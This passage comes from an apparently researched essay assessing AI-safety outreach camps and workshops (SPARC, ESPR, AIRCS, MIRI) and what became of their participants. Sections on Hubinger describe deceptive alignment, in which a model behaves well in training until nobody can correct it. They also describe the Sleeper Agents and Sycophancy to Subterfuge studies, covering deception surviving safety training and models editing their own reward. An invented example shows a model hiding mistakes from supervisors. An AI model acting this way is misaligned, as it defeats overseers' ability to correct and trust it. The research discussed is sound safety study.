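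The budget therefore leaves out the camp's most valuable resource, the time of skilled people. If each of the five gave six weeks a year (an invented figure) to teaching, planning and fundraising, the camp used about seven months of their time, much of which might have gone into research. Open Philanthropy evidently saw this as a real drawback, because its grant was partly meant to help pay for a logistics manager so that Christiano, Steinhardt and the others could do more of their other work.

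### What became of the students

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of any SPARC class. On its website, SPARC describes its alumni as "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies" without giving names or numbers. If every class since 2012 had about thirty students, the camp has offered some 450 places, but it has fewer alumni than that because at least one student, Chen, attended twice. The students of the first few summers are now around thirty years old, so a survey of their careers would be fairly easy.

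The evidence so far comes from a few people who have talked about attending. The most prominent is Alexandr Wang, who described in *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang About the Data Pillar* (Thompson, 2024) a camp he attended in about 2014. He said it was run mostly by effective altruists, with Christiano among the organizers. The transcript spells the camp's name "Spark", but the description fits SPARC.

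Wang had reached the last selection round for the US olympiad teams in mathematics, physics and computing, but made none of them. He left high school a year early to work as an engineer at Quora, and went to the camp shortly before he started at MIT. The staff there told him that deep learning was one of the most important things anyone could work on. This method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data had recently begun to work well on images. The staff were already arguing that if deep learning kept improving, it would lead to AI as capable as people, and that making such AI safe would be one of the biggest problems.

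Wang knew little about deep learning, so he spent a year at MIT studying it. In his dorm room he trained a network to recognize emotions in photographs of faces, using tutorial code for a different image task and his own set of pictures. After twelve hours of training, it beat every other method he knew of. Since he had changed almost nothing except the data, he concluded that data mattered most, and he noticed that few talented people were working on it. In 2016 he founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data that people have labeled or written. By the time of the interview, investors had valued it at $13.8 billion. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble to keep* that a year later Meta chose Wang to head a new laboratory for building "superintelligence".

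By Wang's account, the camp changed the direction of his career. He heard that deep learning was important and that making it safe was important, and he built a company on the first idea. This looks like a failure to anyone who wanted SPARC to produce alignment researchers, and perhaps worse than a failure, since Scale AI's data helps developers build more capable systems. It's harder to judge by the founders' broader aim of having thoughtful people build AI, because we would need to know whether two weeks with Christiano made Wang more careful than he would otherwise have been.

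He might well have come to AI without the camp. He was about to enter MIT just as deep learning was taking off, and he had already spent a year in Silicon Valley. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also started in mathematics contests. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that many of the people he had looked up to at the national mathematics camp, a different program, now work at OpenAI. Talented mathematicians evidently end up at AI companies without SPARC's help. Some of SPARC's students were likely to build AI anyway, which makes the broader aim more sensible but also means that the camp deserves only part of the credit or blame when one of them does.

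Chen estimated that he had picked up at SPARC perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used. He listed twelve lessons, among them guarding his time, thinking in probabilities, writing more, and having friends who found it normal to discuss how to live well. Another was a greater willingness to take unusual paths, such as "essentially dropping out of high school" to train for the Olympiad. Neither AI nor effective altruism is on the list. In 2018 he added that the description had become less accurate because both his values and the camp had changed substantially, but he didn't explain how.

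Another alumnus, who recommended the camp on LessWrong in *SPARC applications are now live*, already read the forum before attending. This student valued the camp mostly for the people there, and wrote that you can know in theory that people your age work on interesting things, but "until you actually meet them, it doesn't become real". Someone who reads LessWrong in high school might have found alignment research without a camp, much like the adults who came to MIRI's workshops.

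Davey mentioned two more outcomes, neither of them safety research. A few alumni interested in AI had founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance, and others were running a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. Some alumni have probably gone into alignment research, trading or academic mathematics, but there is no public count of how many chose each. Zhang compared the groups that former students were forming to "a bunch of little sparks" and said he didn't quite know what they would become.

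### What the instructors got out of it

The camp may have mattered as much to its instructors as to its students. Every summer it brought several young researchers together for two weeks, and AI came up regularly in conversation. In 2016 Christiano, Steinhardt and Schulman, with three researchers at Google, published a widely read paper on practical problems in AI safety. Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford mathematics student whom Critch listed among the instructors for 2013, later worked with Christiano at OpenAI on using people's judgments of language models' output to train the models.

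The camp may not have caused these collaborations, because several of the founders already had a lot in common. Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Critch and Salamon taught together at the 2012 minicamps. The founders liked each other enough to run a summer camp without pay, so they would probably have found other things to do together. The camp may have done more for guest speakers and instructors who joined later, because it gave them a reason to spend time with people they might otherwise have met only briefly.

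The friendships mattered to the students too. Wang took deep learning seriously because of who was talking about it, and a camp with the same timetable but hired counselors would probably not have had that effect.

### The European camps

In 2016 SPARC's organizers helped start a European pilot called EuroSPARC. PAIR's *FAQs* give its later history. The camp became ESPR and met in Britain in 2017 and 2018. When it left CFAR in 2019, its operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague. From 2022 the team had enough money to run several camps a year. It expanded into Asia, and in 2023 it put all its camps under the name FABRIC.

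People described ESPR's purpose in different ways. Davey called it "explicitly focused on AI risk". Open Philanthropy first supported ESPR as a two-week camp for about forty students aged 16 to 19, and described its curriculum as varied but mostly related to science and mathematics. But it also expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", which for Open Philanthropy included AI risk. Both descriptions could be accurate if students spent most of their class time on mathematics and much of their free time talking about AI.

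FABRIC now keeps most of its AI material in a separate camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), which began in 2023. PAIR covers how current AI systems work and how they compare with mathematical theories of the mind. For 2026, ESPR offered game theory, cryptography, logic, cognitive science and the evaluation of AI systems. FABRIC scheduled both ten-day camps for the summer of 2026 in Somerset, England, and PAIR planned for about thirty students and a dozen staff. Tuition, food and lodging are free at both camps, which ESPR credits to a grant from Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic funder.

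### SPARC in 2026

SPARC has also left CFAR and is now its own registered nonprofit, still with Zhang as director. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* describes its August 2024 grant to the camp as an "exit grant". The camp now costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, and trading firms have provided $120,000. In its recent appeal for funds, SPARC said it would rather not have trading firms as its only sponsors.

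Trading firms and the AI safety field seem to compete for these students. The firms hire mathematicians, and they now cover most of the cost of a camp whose founders wanted to interest mathematicians in AI safety. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, while people who have worked at BlueDot and at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, teach AI safety. Speakers have come from the AI company Anthropic and the investment firm Citadel. Students also get time for their own projects, and one group built a zip line to carry food between buildings.

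In 2012 few teenagers had come across an argument about AI risk. According to SPARC, its students now arrive interested in subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A student who already has that interest might go into alignment research without the camp, so the skeptic's objection to the adult workshops increasingly applies to SPARC too.

### Is sixteen the right age?

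The best evidence for reaching people early comes from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. Rose reported that respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. About 178 people also answered a question about the best age to first hear of them, and both the average and the median were about 16.

People answered in their own words, so Rose had to convert phrases to ages. He counted "in high school" as 16. Six people wrote something like "the earlier the better", which he arbitrarily counted as 12, and three said they should have heard at birth. Leaving out those six raises the average only to 16.3, so his choice of 12 made little difference.

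Many respondents gave the practical reason that they had chosen what to study at university before they knew which problems they would want to work on, and would have chosen differently had they known. Some wished they had done their soul-searching before they arrived at university. Others had been interested in ethics well before they were 16 and were dissatisfied with the usual ways for teenagers to do good.

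Only five people, about 3 percent of those who answered, wished they had heard two to four years later. Three of the five had first heard at 18 or younger. Those three made up about 6 percent of that age group, which implies that the group had only about fifty people.

Rose cautioned that respondents might like to think they would always have been sympathetic, or might remember their younger selves as more like their present selves than they were. He still considered the answers meaningful evidence for reaching out to high school students.

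The survey answers are weaker evidence than they look, mainly because of who answered. Suppose a hundred sixteen-year-olds hear about these ideas at a camp. Twenty go on to work on them and are glad they heard so young. The other eighty lose interest, and some come to feel that adults took advantage of their age. A survey of people in the field would reach only the twenty and would find almost no regret. Also, just 9 percent of Open Philanthropy's respondents, or about twenty people, had heard of the ideas by 16. Nearly everyone else who recommended that age had to imagine what hearing about them then would have been like.

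The question was also about hearing of ideas, which students can do in a library. A camp influences them more strongly because they live for two weeks with adults they admire, far from anyone who might disagree. Wang said he turned to deep learning because everyone he considered "much smarter than me and older than me" told him it mattered. They turned out to be right, but he would have had trouble telling if they had been wrong. An adult at an AIRCS workshop could at least compare the staff's claims with the views of others in their profession.

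Zhang responded to this kind of worry by saying that the staff talked a lot about effective altruism but "we don't push the students to become EA". According to Davey, they also didn't push students toward AI, and hoped that some would become leaders in medicine and law as well. Chen's list of lessons supports this account, at least for the early years, and so does the decision to make half the classes optional.

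However, staff can steer students without pushing them. "We expose them to good ideas," Zhang said, and the staff decided which ideas were good. In 2016, one donor feared that CFAR's like-minded staff would teach only the reasoning that led to their own conclusions. That fear is more reasonable when the students are sixteen, although a similar concern applies to most teachers. It would help to know whether students also heard from a well-informed person who thought the danger was exaggerated, and whether anyone told them why the camp's funders were paying. The published class titles aren't enough to tell.

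Defenders can reply that someone will recruit these teenagers anyway. Universities and technology companies compete for olympiad winners, and a student who never hears an argument about AI safety may just accept the first offer. This is a good reason to let students hear the case for AI safety, but it doesn't show that they need to hear it at sixteen. Christiano became interested in rationality as an undergraduate, while he was deciding what to do with his life, and mathematicians can move into AI fairly late. The survey respondents who regretted their choice of degree may have had more to lose by waiting than SPARC's students did.

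Another risk is that alumni will build AI instead of making it safe. Suppose that in a class of thirty, the camp leads three students to work on AI who otherwise wouldn't have. One goes into safety research and two help build more capable systems. If faster progress in AI is harmful, the class does good overall only if the safety researcher does more than twice as much good as each of the other two does harm. The founders could argue that the camp may have made the two builders more careful, or that their employers would otherwise have hired somebody less thoughtful. No class has been followed up, so we don't know how many alumni went into each kind of work because of the camp.

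FABRIC takes precautions with its younger students. PAIR admits nobody under 16, citing the venue's rules. Staff meet minors at the airport, and some have certificates in first aid and crisis intervention. Parents will care about these precautions, but can't learn from them how much a camp wants to influence their child's choice of career.

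## What participants did next, and whether the work was worth recruiting for

CFAR's counts did not cover what people achieved after they were hired. A programmer who joined MIRI in 2018 counted as a success in December 2019, regardless of what the work was or how little came of it. Defenders and critics could therefore agree on who was hired and still disagree about whether the hires did any good.

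### Two lists made at the time

It is fairer to look for everyone on a list made before anyone knew how things would turn out, because starting from today's best-known alumni turns up mostly successes.

One such list comes from January 2017, when CFAR profiled six people at MIRI. CFAR picked them because they were doing well, but it couldn't have known what they would do next. The other comes from August 2018, when research interns from MIRI and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) met for a weekend workshop. CHAI (2018) named everyone who came, including seven people from MIRI. The second list is the better sample because the interns had not yet achieved much in the field beyond getting their internships.

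MIRI reported six interns that summer and another due in the fall, which may explain the extra name. The interns worked for ten weeks, mostly on tiling agents. They also attended that year's AI Summer Fellows Program, which received more than 170 applications for 30 places.

| Person | Post when listed | Later work | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | MIRI executive director, 2017 | Unpublished research, then public campaigning for a halt to AI development | MIRI, 2026 |
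| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI researcher, 2017 | Mathematics of agency; co-author of a 2019 paper on learned goals | MIRI until 2024, when it parted with his team |
| Benya Fallenstein | Head of a MIRI research agenda, 2017 | Not followed | MIRI, 2017 |
| Jessica Taylor | Head of a MIRI research agenda, 2017 | Not followed | MIRI, 2017 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | MIRI research fellow, 2017 | Not followed | MIRI, 2017 |
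| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI research associate, 2017 | Not followed | MIRI, 2017 |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI intern, 2018 | OpenAI internship, MIRI research fellow, then Anthropic | Head of a team at Anthropic |
| Alex Appel | MIRI intern, 2018 | Mathematics of learning, with Vanessa Kosoy | Research with Kosoy, 2020 |
| Linda Linsefors | MIRI intern, 2018 | Comments on the 2019 paper; otherwise not followed | MIRI intern, 2018 |
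| Daniel Demski, Alex Mennen, David Simmons, Alex Zhu | MIRI interns, 2018 | Not followed | MIRI interns, 2018 |

People marked "not followed" may or may not have left the field. Soares, Garrabrant and Hubinger were still working on AI risk at the start of 2024. The total number still working on it then could be anywhere from three to thirteen, so the dropout rate can't be calculated from the table.

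Garrabrant and Appel continued the kind of mathematics MIRI had recruited for in 2013. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) named work by each of them as the institute's most interesting public research of the year. Most models of an agent assume a fixed boundary, with observations coming in and actions going out. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat that boundary as one of many ways to divide up a situation, so a company and one of its employees could each count as an agent. Appel and Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" concerns a reasoner whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can go badly wrong then, and the real world is too complicated for anyone to write down a complete list.

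### A paper that began at the summer program

Hubinger read the Sequences around the time he started college, and later ran the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College. At a conference he met people from MIRI, who invited him to a programming internship. That summer he also attended the fellows program, where people were discussing what they called "optimization daemons", as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. His résumé lists the internship in 2017, but it also shows him at Google in the same months, and CHAI listed him with MIRI's group in August 2018.

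The worry about daemons was that training might produce an AI system with a goal different from the one its developers were training it for. Hubinger organized a group to work on this, which led to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper named the problem "inner alignment".

At least some of the five authors came together through the program. Hubinger told Michael in an interview for the podcast *The Inside View* that he had gone to the program and worked on the paper with Vladimir Mikulik and others. Hubinger and his colleagues thanked Linsefors for her comments.

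On AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research, Hubinger explained the problem with a maze. Developers train an AI system on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for getting out. Then they give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A system that can't cope with larger mazes gets lost, which does little harm. One that learned to look for the exit finds it, but one that learned to look for green arrows skillfully navigates to the wrong place. These last two systems behave identically in the small mazes, so the developers could not have told them apart by watching them there.

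Deceptive alignment is a worse version of the same problem. Suppose the arrow-seeking system understands that it is in training, and that its developers will change its goal if it goes after arrows instead of exits. Its best way to get arrows in the long run is to head for the exit now and wait until nobody can correct it. Harder training mazes won't expose it, because it will behave well in those too.

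Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, found it implausible that a system would come to care about anything that happens after its current task, since training adjusts it according to how well it does on that task. Hubinger gave the example of a system that learns to collect red things. If it discovers more red things beyond the current task, it will probably want those too, because ignoring them would take an extra rule that it has no reason to learn in training. He called his own argument "very hand-wavy". He thought most of the existential risk from AI came from failures of inner alignment, but conceded that nobody yet had examples of such deception.

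Hubinger has since tried to create misaligned AI models in order to study them. AXRP's episode 39 (2024) covers two of his Anthropic papers on these "model organisms". "Sleeper Agents" trained language models to deceive and found that the deception persisted through safety training. Because the researchers put the deception there themselves, this is evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not that deception arises by itself. "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" examined whether models that learn to flatter go on to worse behavior, such as editing their own reward.

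Supporters of the programs have a strong example in an undergraduate who heard about a neglected problem over the summer, found collaborators, and was still working on it years later. At MIRI he also mentored Adam Shimi and Mark Xu as they started work in AI safety, and he is now a mentor at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

The program deserves more credit for the paper than for Hubinger's career. He was already an intern at MIRI when he attended, having got there through a conference and his programming skill. He learned about the paper's problem at the program and found at least one co-author there, but people were already talking about daemons, so someone else might have written a similar paper later.

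### Open Philanthropy's review of the research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. To decide, it had to estimate the value of another MIRI researcher. Judging the workshops requires the same estimate.

It asked MIRI for its best results from the previous eighteen months, with preference given to work by newer staff, so that it could judge what one more recruit might contribute. MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result. Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, four of the six people on CFAR's 2017 list, each wrote or co-wrote at least one of the papers.

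Two of four technical advisers read each paper. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who handled AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

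Reviewers were mostly disappointed. They considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the whole set to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought such a student would do substantially more with a supervisor.

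MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, which at that rate comes to roughly $2.5 million over eighteen months. That looks like poor value compared with the work of one unsupervised student, although MIRI's budget also paid for work outside the five results.

The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all rely on deep learning, so that scenario now looks like the relevant one.

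Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger sum. It also reconsidered the value of the first summer fellows program, which it thought had succeeded in recruiting for MIRI. It had guessed that this recruiting might be quite valuable when it decided to fund CFAR, but after the review it wrote that it had "a substantially lower estimate", though it was "still quite unsure".

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. That is a reasonable point about unfamiliar research, but an institute that had made no progress could make the same prediction. The review was also incomplete, because no outside reviewer saw the unpublished result, logical induction, which Dewey and Christiano assessed from a presentation.

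The following year, a highly regarded machine learning researcher gave logical induction a very positive review. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical on balance because of its advisers' arguments, but it now saw a much better case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

Garrabrant, who was mainly responsible for logical induction, had come through the summer program whose recruiting Open Philanthropy had just criticized. One exceptional recruit can be worth more than several ordinary ones, and a review of five results may easily miss the one that matters. The 2017 reviewer praised the quality of the research, but that did not settle whether logical induction would make an AI system built by deep learning any safer.

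Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI because it expected the grant to increase the number of technical people who thought carefully about AI risk, a benefit that did not depend on MIRI's research agenda. One example is Hubinger, who said in 2020 that his views were "pretty distinct" from those of many colleagues at MIRI, because he studied current kinds of AI while they mostly looked for a different and safer way to build it. Someone with a low opinion of MIRI's mathematics can still think that MIRI did well to recruit him.

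### The research that AIRCS hired for

The programmers who came through AIRCS mostly joined a different part of MIRI. In 2017 the institute began a new set of research projects that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares later described the part he cared about most as an attempt to find new practical foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments used to train today's neural networks. MIRI kept this work private by default, partly for fear that it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

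That secrecy may be one reason Arthur Milchior left his workshop without knowing what a developer at MIRI would do. Others did join MIRI, including Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer who had worked on planning and prediction at Cruise Automation. He attended one of the workshops and was on MIRI's research staff by 2018.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They also felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue the project, and others started new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million on all its activities that year.

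AIRCS ended when MIRI no longer had the research programs for which it had sponsored the workshops. Anna Salamon explained in October 2021 that this, more than the pandemic, was why they hadn't resumed once vaccines were available. She was still interested in running something similar for any group that would help with the costs or provide researchers.

This makes CFAR's December 2019 figures harder to interpret. CFAR counted MIRI's six AIRCS hires a year before MIRI's leaders gave up on the research AIRCS was recruiting for. If most of the six worked on that research, their work probably had little direct benefit. They may have learned a lot and used it elsewhere, but they could not show a later employer much of their work.

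A MIRI employee, apparently Duncan Sabien, wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. He thought MIRI was fairly good at estimating a project's chances of success in advance.

Another commenter asked which projects had succeeded, which had failed, and what each had cost. The employee replied that MIRI wanted donors who would let it try unusual things without justifying each one at length. That may suit some donors, but a programmer deciding whether to leave a good job in 2019 had to trust MIRI's judgment about a project she couldn't read about beforehand. Outsiders still can't tell whether that trust was justified.

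### From research to public campaigning

MIRI's next change of direction went further. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explained that policy and communication would probably rank above research from then on. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they had found the public more receptive to warnings about extinction than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until human-level AI.

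Bourgon also listed MIRI's earlier strategies, which were building communities until about 2012, mathematics from 2013, and engineering-heavy research from 2017. None of the last three strategies had been tried for a decade, and a recruit in their twenties could expect to still be working after MIRI dropped the one they had joined for. One reader wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work at all. Another predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but would discourage people from technical research.

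People inside MIRI disagreed too. In a note to the announcement, one staff member argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. They also thought that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described a growing communications team and a new AI governance research group. Two months later, MIRI announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant. The leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against it. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone at MIRI explained that the leaders no longer had enough hope in this research to support it themselves. Another commenter asked how the researchers would make a living.

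Several former members applied jointly for funding through a new network called AFFINE, but received only a little. A supporter first thought the separation was a very bad move but later saw advantages in it, because the researchers could set their own agenda and raise their own funds. Without a new institution, though, they would mostly have to apply for grants individually.

MIRI recruited mathematicians for more than a decade and then gave up the team that worked on its original problems, and critics can fairly count that against it. Its leaders were pessimistic about nearly all alignment research, including work done elsewhere, and thought time was running out, but they did not conclude that the mathematics was wrong. The MIRI employee who defended the failed research push called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to how people in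 AI discuss agency.

Soares's career is even harder to judge. MIRI recruited him to work on logic, but he now spends much of his time on public outreach. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), in the first half of 2026 he spoke at Harvard, joined a TV-style panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and appeared at a summit for chief executives. If a halt to AI development is both desirable and possible, the December 2013 workshop may have mattered most because of this outreach, which nobody there had in mind.

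MIRI's record as a communicator gives some reason for doubt. In 2016, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Some commenters on the 2025 fundraiser made similar complaints about how MIRI's leaders respond to critics. MIRI can reply that it now mostly addresses policymakers and the general public. As of October 2026, it was still updating a memo on China's willingness to negotiate about AI.

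### Jobs at AI companies

People who admire Hubinger's research can still disagree about whether he should do it at Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team. He wrote in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024) that the company had given the team a mandate to show by experiment how the company's alignment strategies could fail. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he connected the work to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk that requires internal review.

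People who count a job at an AI company as a gain think safety research does the most good close to the most important AI systems. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that safety researchers would probably have more impact at top AI companies than at MIRI. Someone inside a company can test a model before its release and argue with the people who decide whether to release it.

Hubinger made an argument while he was still at MIRI that also supports taking company jobs, although he did not offer it for that purpose. He expected training an advanced AI system to cost far more than running one. Because training would be so expensive, developers would avoid risk by copying whatever worked for the first company to succeed, and later systems would be about as well aligned as the first. If he was right, people at that first company would have unusual influence over later systems, which is a reason to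 work at a company that might be first, provided that its safety researchers can change what it builds.

MIRI's current position supports the opposite view. If smarter-than-human AI is likely to kill everyone, and nobody knows how to make it safe, then a company that builds it does harm however careful its staff are. MIRI also thinks most alignment research avoids the hardest parts of the problem. On that view, a talented recruit does little to make AI safer but helps the company look responsible, and may also help it commercially. Hubinger himself observed that alignment is useful for almost anything people want from AI, since customers want systems that do what they ask.

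Suppose Priya, the invented topologist, leaves MIRI for an AI company in 2021. Shortly before a release, she finds that a new model hides its mistakes from the people who supervise it. Her team fixes the fault in two weeks, and the company releases the model. If the company would otherwise have released it with the fault, Priya has made the world safer. If it would have held the model back for a year, the same work, done with the same skill and intentions, has brought forward a more capable system that may have other faults she missed.

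The answer also depends on whether the company makes its rivals move faster. People who believe other developers would carry on at the same speed regardless tend to think it better for at least one leading company to employ many safety researchers. Those who believe each strong competitor makes the others hurry will give the researchers less credit, and may blame them for strengthening one more competitor.

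Recent events suggest that people inside these companies don't simply defend faster progress. In June 2026, as MIRI noted, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute reported in its August 2026 newsletter that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. But asking for the option falls far short of stopping, and MIRI used Anthropic's statement to urge its readers to press politicians for an international halt.

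In *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger asked what Anthropic, his employer, should do differently, and said that finding its mistakes was one of his team's core responsibilities. He said people were welcome to reply that the company should shut down, but that he had heard this before and didn't find it very useful. He promised to read every reply but expected to answer few or none, to avoid revealing anything private. The same confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to learn how often his team has changed a decision about a release, which they would most need to know to decide between the two readings.

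## The case that the programs harmed some participants

Some people who had worked at MIRI or CFAR, or had lived among those who did, said the community around the two organizations had damaged people's mental health. That would be a more serious harm than a wasted career, the worst workshop outcome discussed so far.

The charge is strongest when it considers several conditions together. Workshop guests spent days in a house with the instructors and practiced changing their habits, feelings and beliefs. Many of the instructors thought that AI might kill everyone and that hardly anybody was working to prevent it. Guests who did well could end up working for the instructors, living with them, and having few friends outside their circle. Plenty of people cope with one of these conditions at a time. Therapy clients discuss painful memories with someone who isn't a prospective employer, and nurses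 do work that lives depend on, but most go home to people with other jobs.

Suppose Priya, the invented topologist, tells a workshop instructor how ashamed she was when she failed an exam. Two years later she works at MIRI, rents a room from another workshop guest, and still talks to the instructor about her problems. Then she starts to doubt that MIRI's research will help. If she says so and leaves, she may lose her job, her room and most of her friends in the same month. The instructor may treat her doubt as one more problem to fix. She also thinks that if her doubts are wrong, people could die because she left.

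Other complaints were milder. Arthur Milchior disliked that people who might hire him asked about his feelings, and respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey felt negatively about rationalist influences more often than about other influences. The evidence for the serious charge is mostly a few people's accounts.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) is the fullest account of the alleged harm. Taylor had led MIRI's machine learning agenda, and CFAR had presented her as one of its successes in January 2017. She had a psychotic break that October.

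Taylor wrote about it four years later, after Zoe Curzi described her own bad experiences at Leverage Research, another ambitious Bay Area group that experimented with psychology. A commentator had claimed that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented such things. Taylor thought this was plainly false, and that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

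Taylor had taken psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several deep psychological problems at once, an attempt she later called overly ambitious. She came to believe that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. For several days she hardly moved because she was afraid of hurting the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months. She had not fully recovered when she wrote her account.

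Taylor thought her surroundings had helped to shape these beliefs. By early 2017, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had come to expect human-level AI much sooner than before. MIRI became secretive and told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. When Taylor wanted to publish a blog post estimating when such AI would arrive, people discouraged her because open discussion might make it come sooner. She suggested it was no surprise that she came to believe she could destroy the world with subtle movements of her mind, since she had spent more than a year taking seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy it.

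Taylor also described "debugging", in which one person helps another find and remove psychological obstacles. In her account, people with more standing usually debugged those with less, and Anna Salamon, who then ran CFAR, did a lot of it. Taylor had heard that at CFAR these conversations got mixed up with disputes over who should stay in the organization. She once asked an instructor whether the plan was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later responded that some people did have that plan, but that others usually accepted people who didn't want to change.

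Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric hospitals, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She also mentioned two suicides in the wider community, which she associated with a breakaway group. But she noted that some of the people affected had worked for neither organization, which made it hard to hold the organizations responsible. This was especially true of CFAR, because it was never clear who was part of it.

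She also described benefits from her time at MIRI. She did some of her best research there, made many of her friends through it, and had no problem with overscheduling. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google, and had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her. She thought that ordinary companies often harm their employees too, and that San Francisco startups regularly turn into something like cults.

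Taylor went to her CFAR workshop in January 2015, almost three years before her breakdown, and most of what she described happened at work or among friends, so there is little basis for blaming the workshop's four days of classes. But CFAR had claimed some credit for her joining MIRI, which makes it hard for CFAR to disregard how she was treated there.

### The argument over what had caused it

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he corrected her description of MIRI's plans. She had written that Soares often spoke of needing a plan to save the world, such as having a small group use advanced AI to take it over. He said that plan was only an example and that the small group didn't have to be MIRI.

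Salamon had more reason than most to be defensive, but she was relieved that Taylor had raised the subject. She disagreed with a couple of details but said she knew of other details that supported Taylor's overall account.

The reply that changed most readers' minds was a comment on Taylor's post by Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, who argued that she had left out the main cause. He thought that most, and maybe all, of the people who had become psychotic were connected either with Michael Vassar, who had led MIRI many years earlier, or with a breakaway group around a former CFAR guest called Ziz. Alexander wrote that Vassar's circle taught people to see society, including MIRI and CFAR, as corrupt, and sometimes encouraged them to take psychedelics. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

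Vassar denied it. After the two men talked, Alexander added a correction. They agreed that several related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people there, though he may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that spread and did harm, and Vassar still disagreed.

Taylor argued that Alexander's positions were inconsistent. If Vassar can drive people to psychosis through occasional conversations, even people he has barely met, then Leverage was not so foolish to worry about people planting harmful ideas in each other's minds. If such influence is mostly imaginary, then the case against Vassar is close to a witch hunt. One reader replied that people might differ enormously in how much they can influence others, in which case it would make sense to worry about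 one person in ten thousand and ignore the rest. Taylor said someone should then find out how those few people do it.

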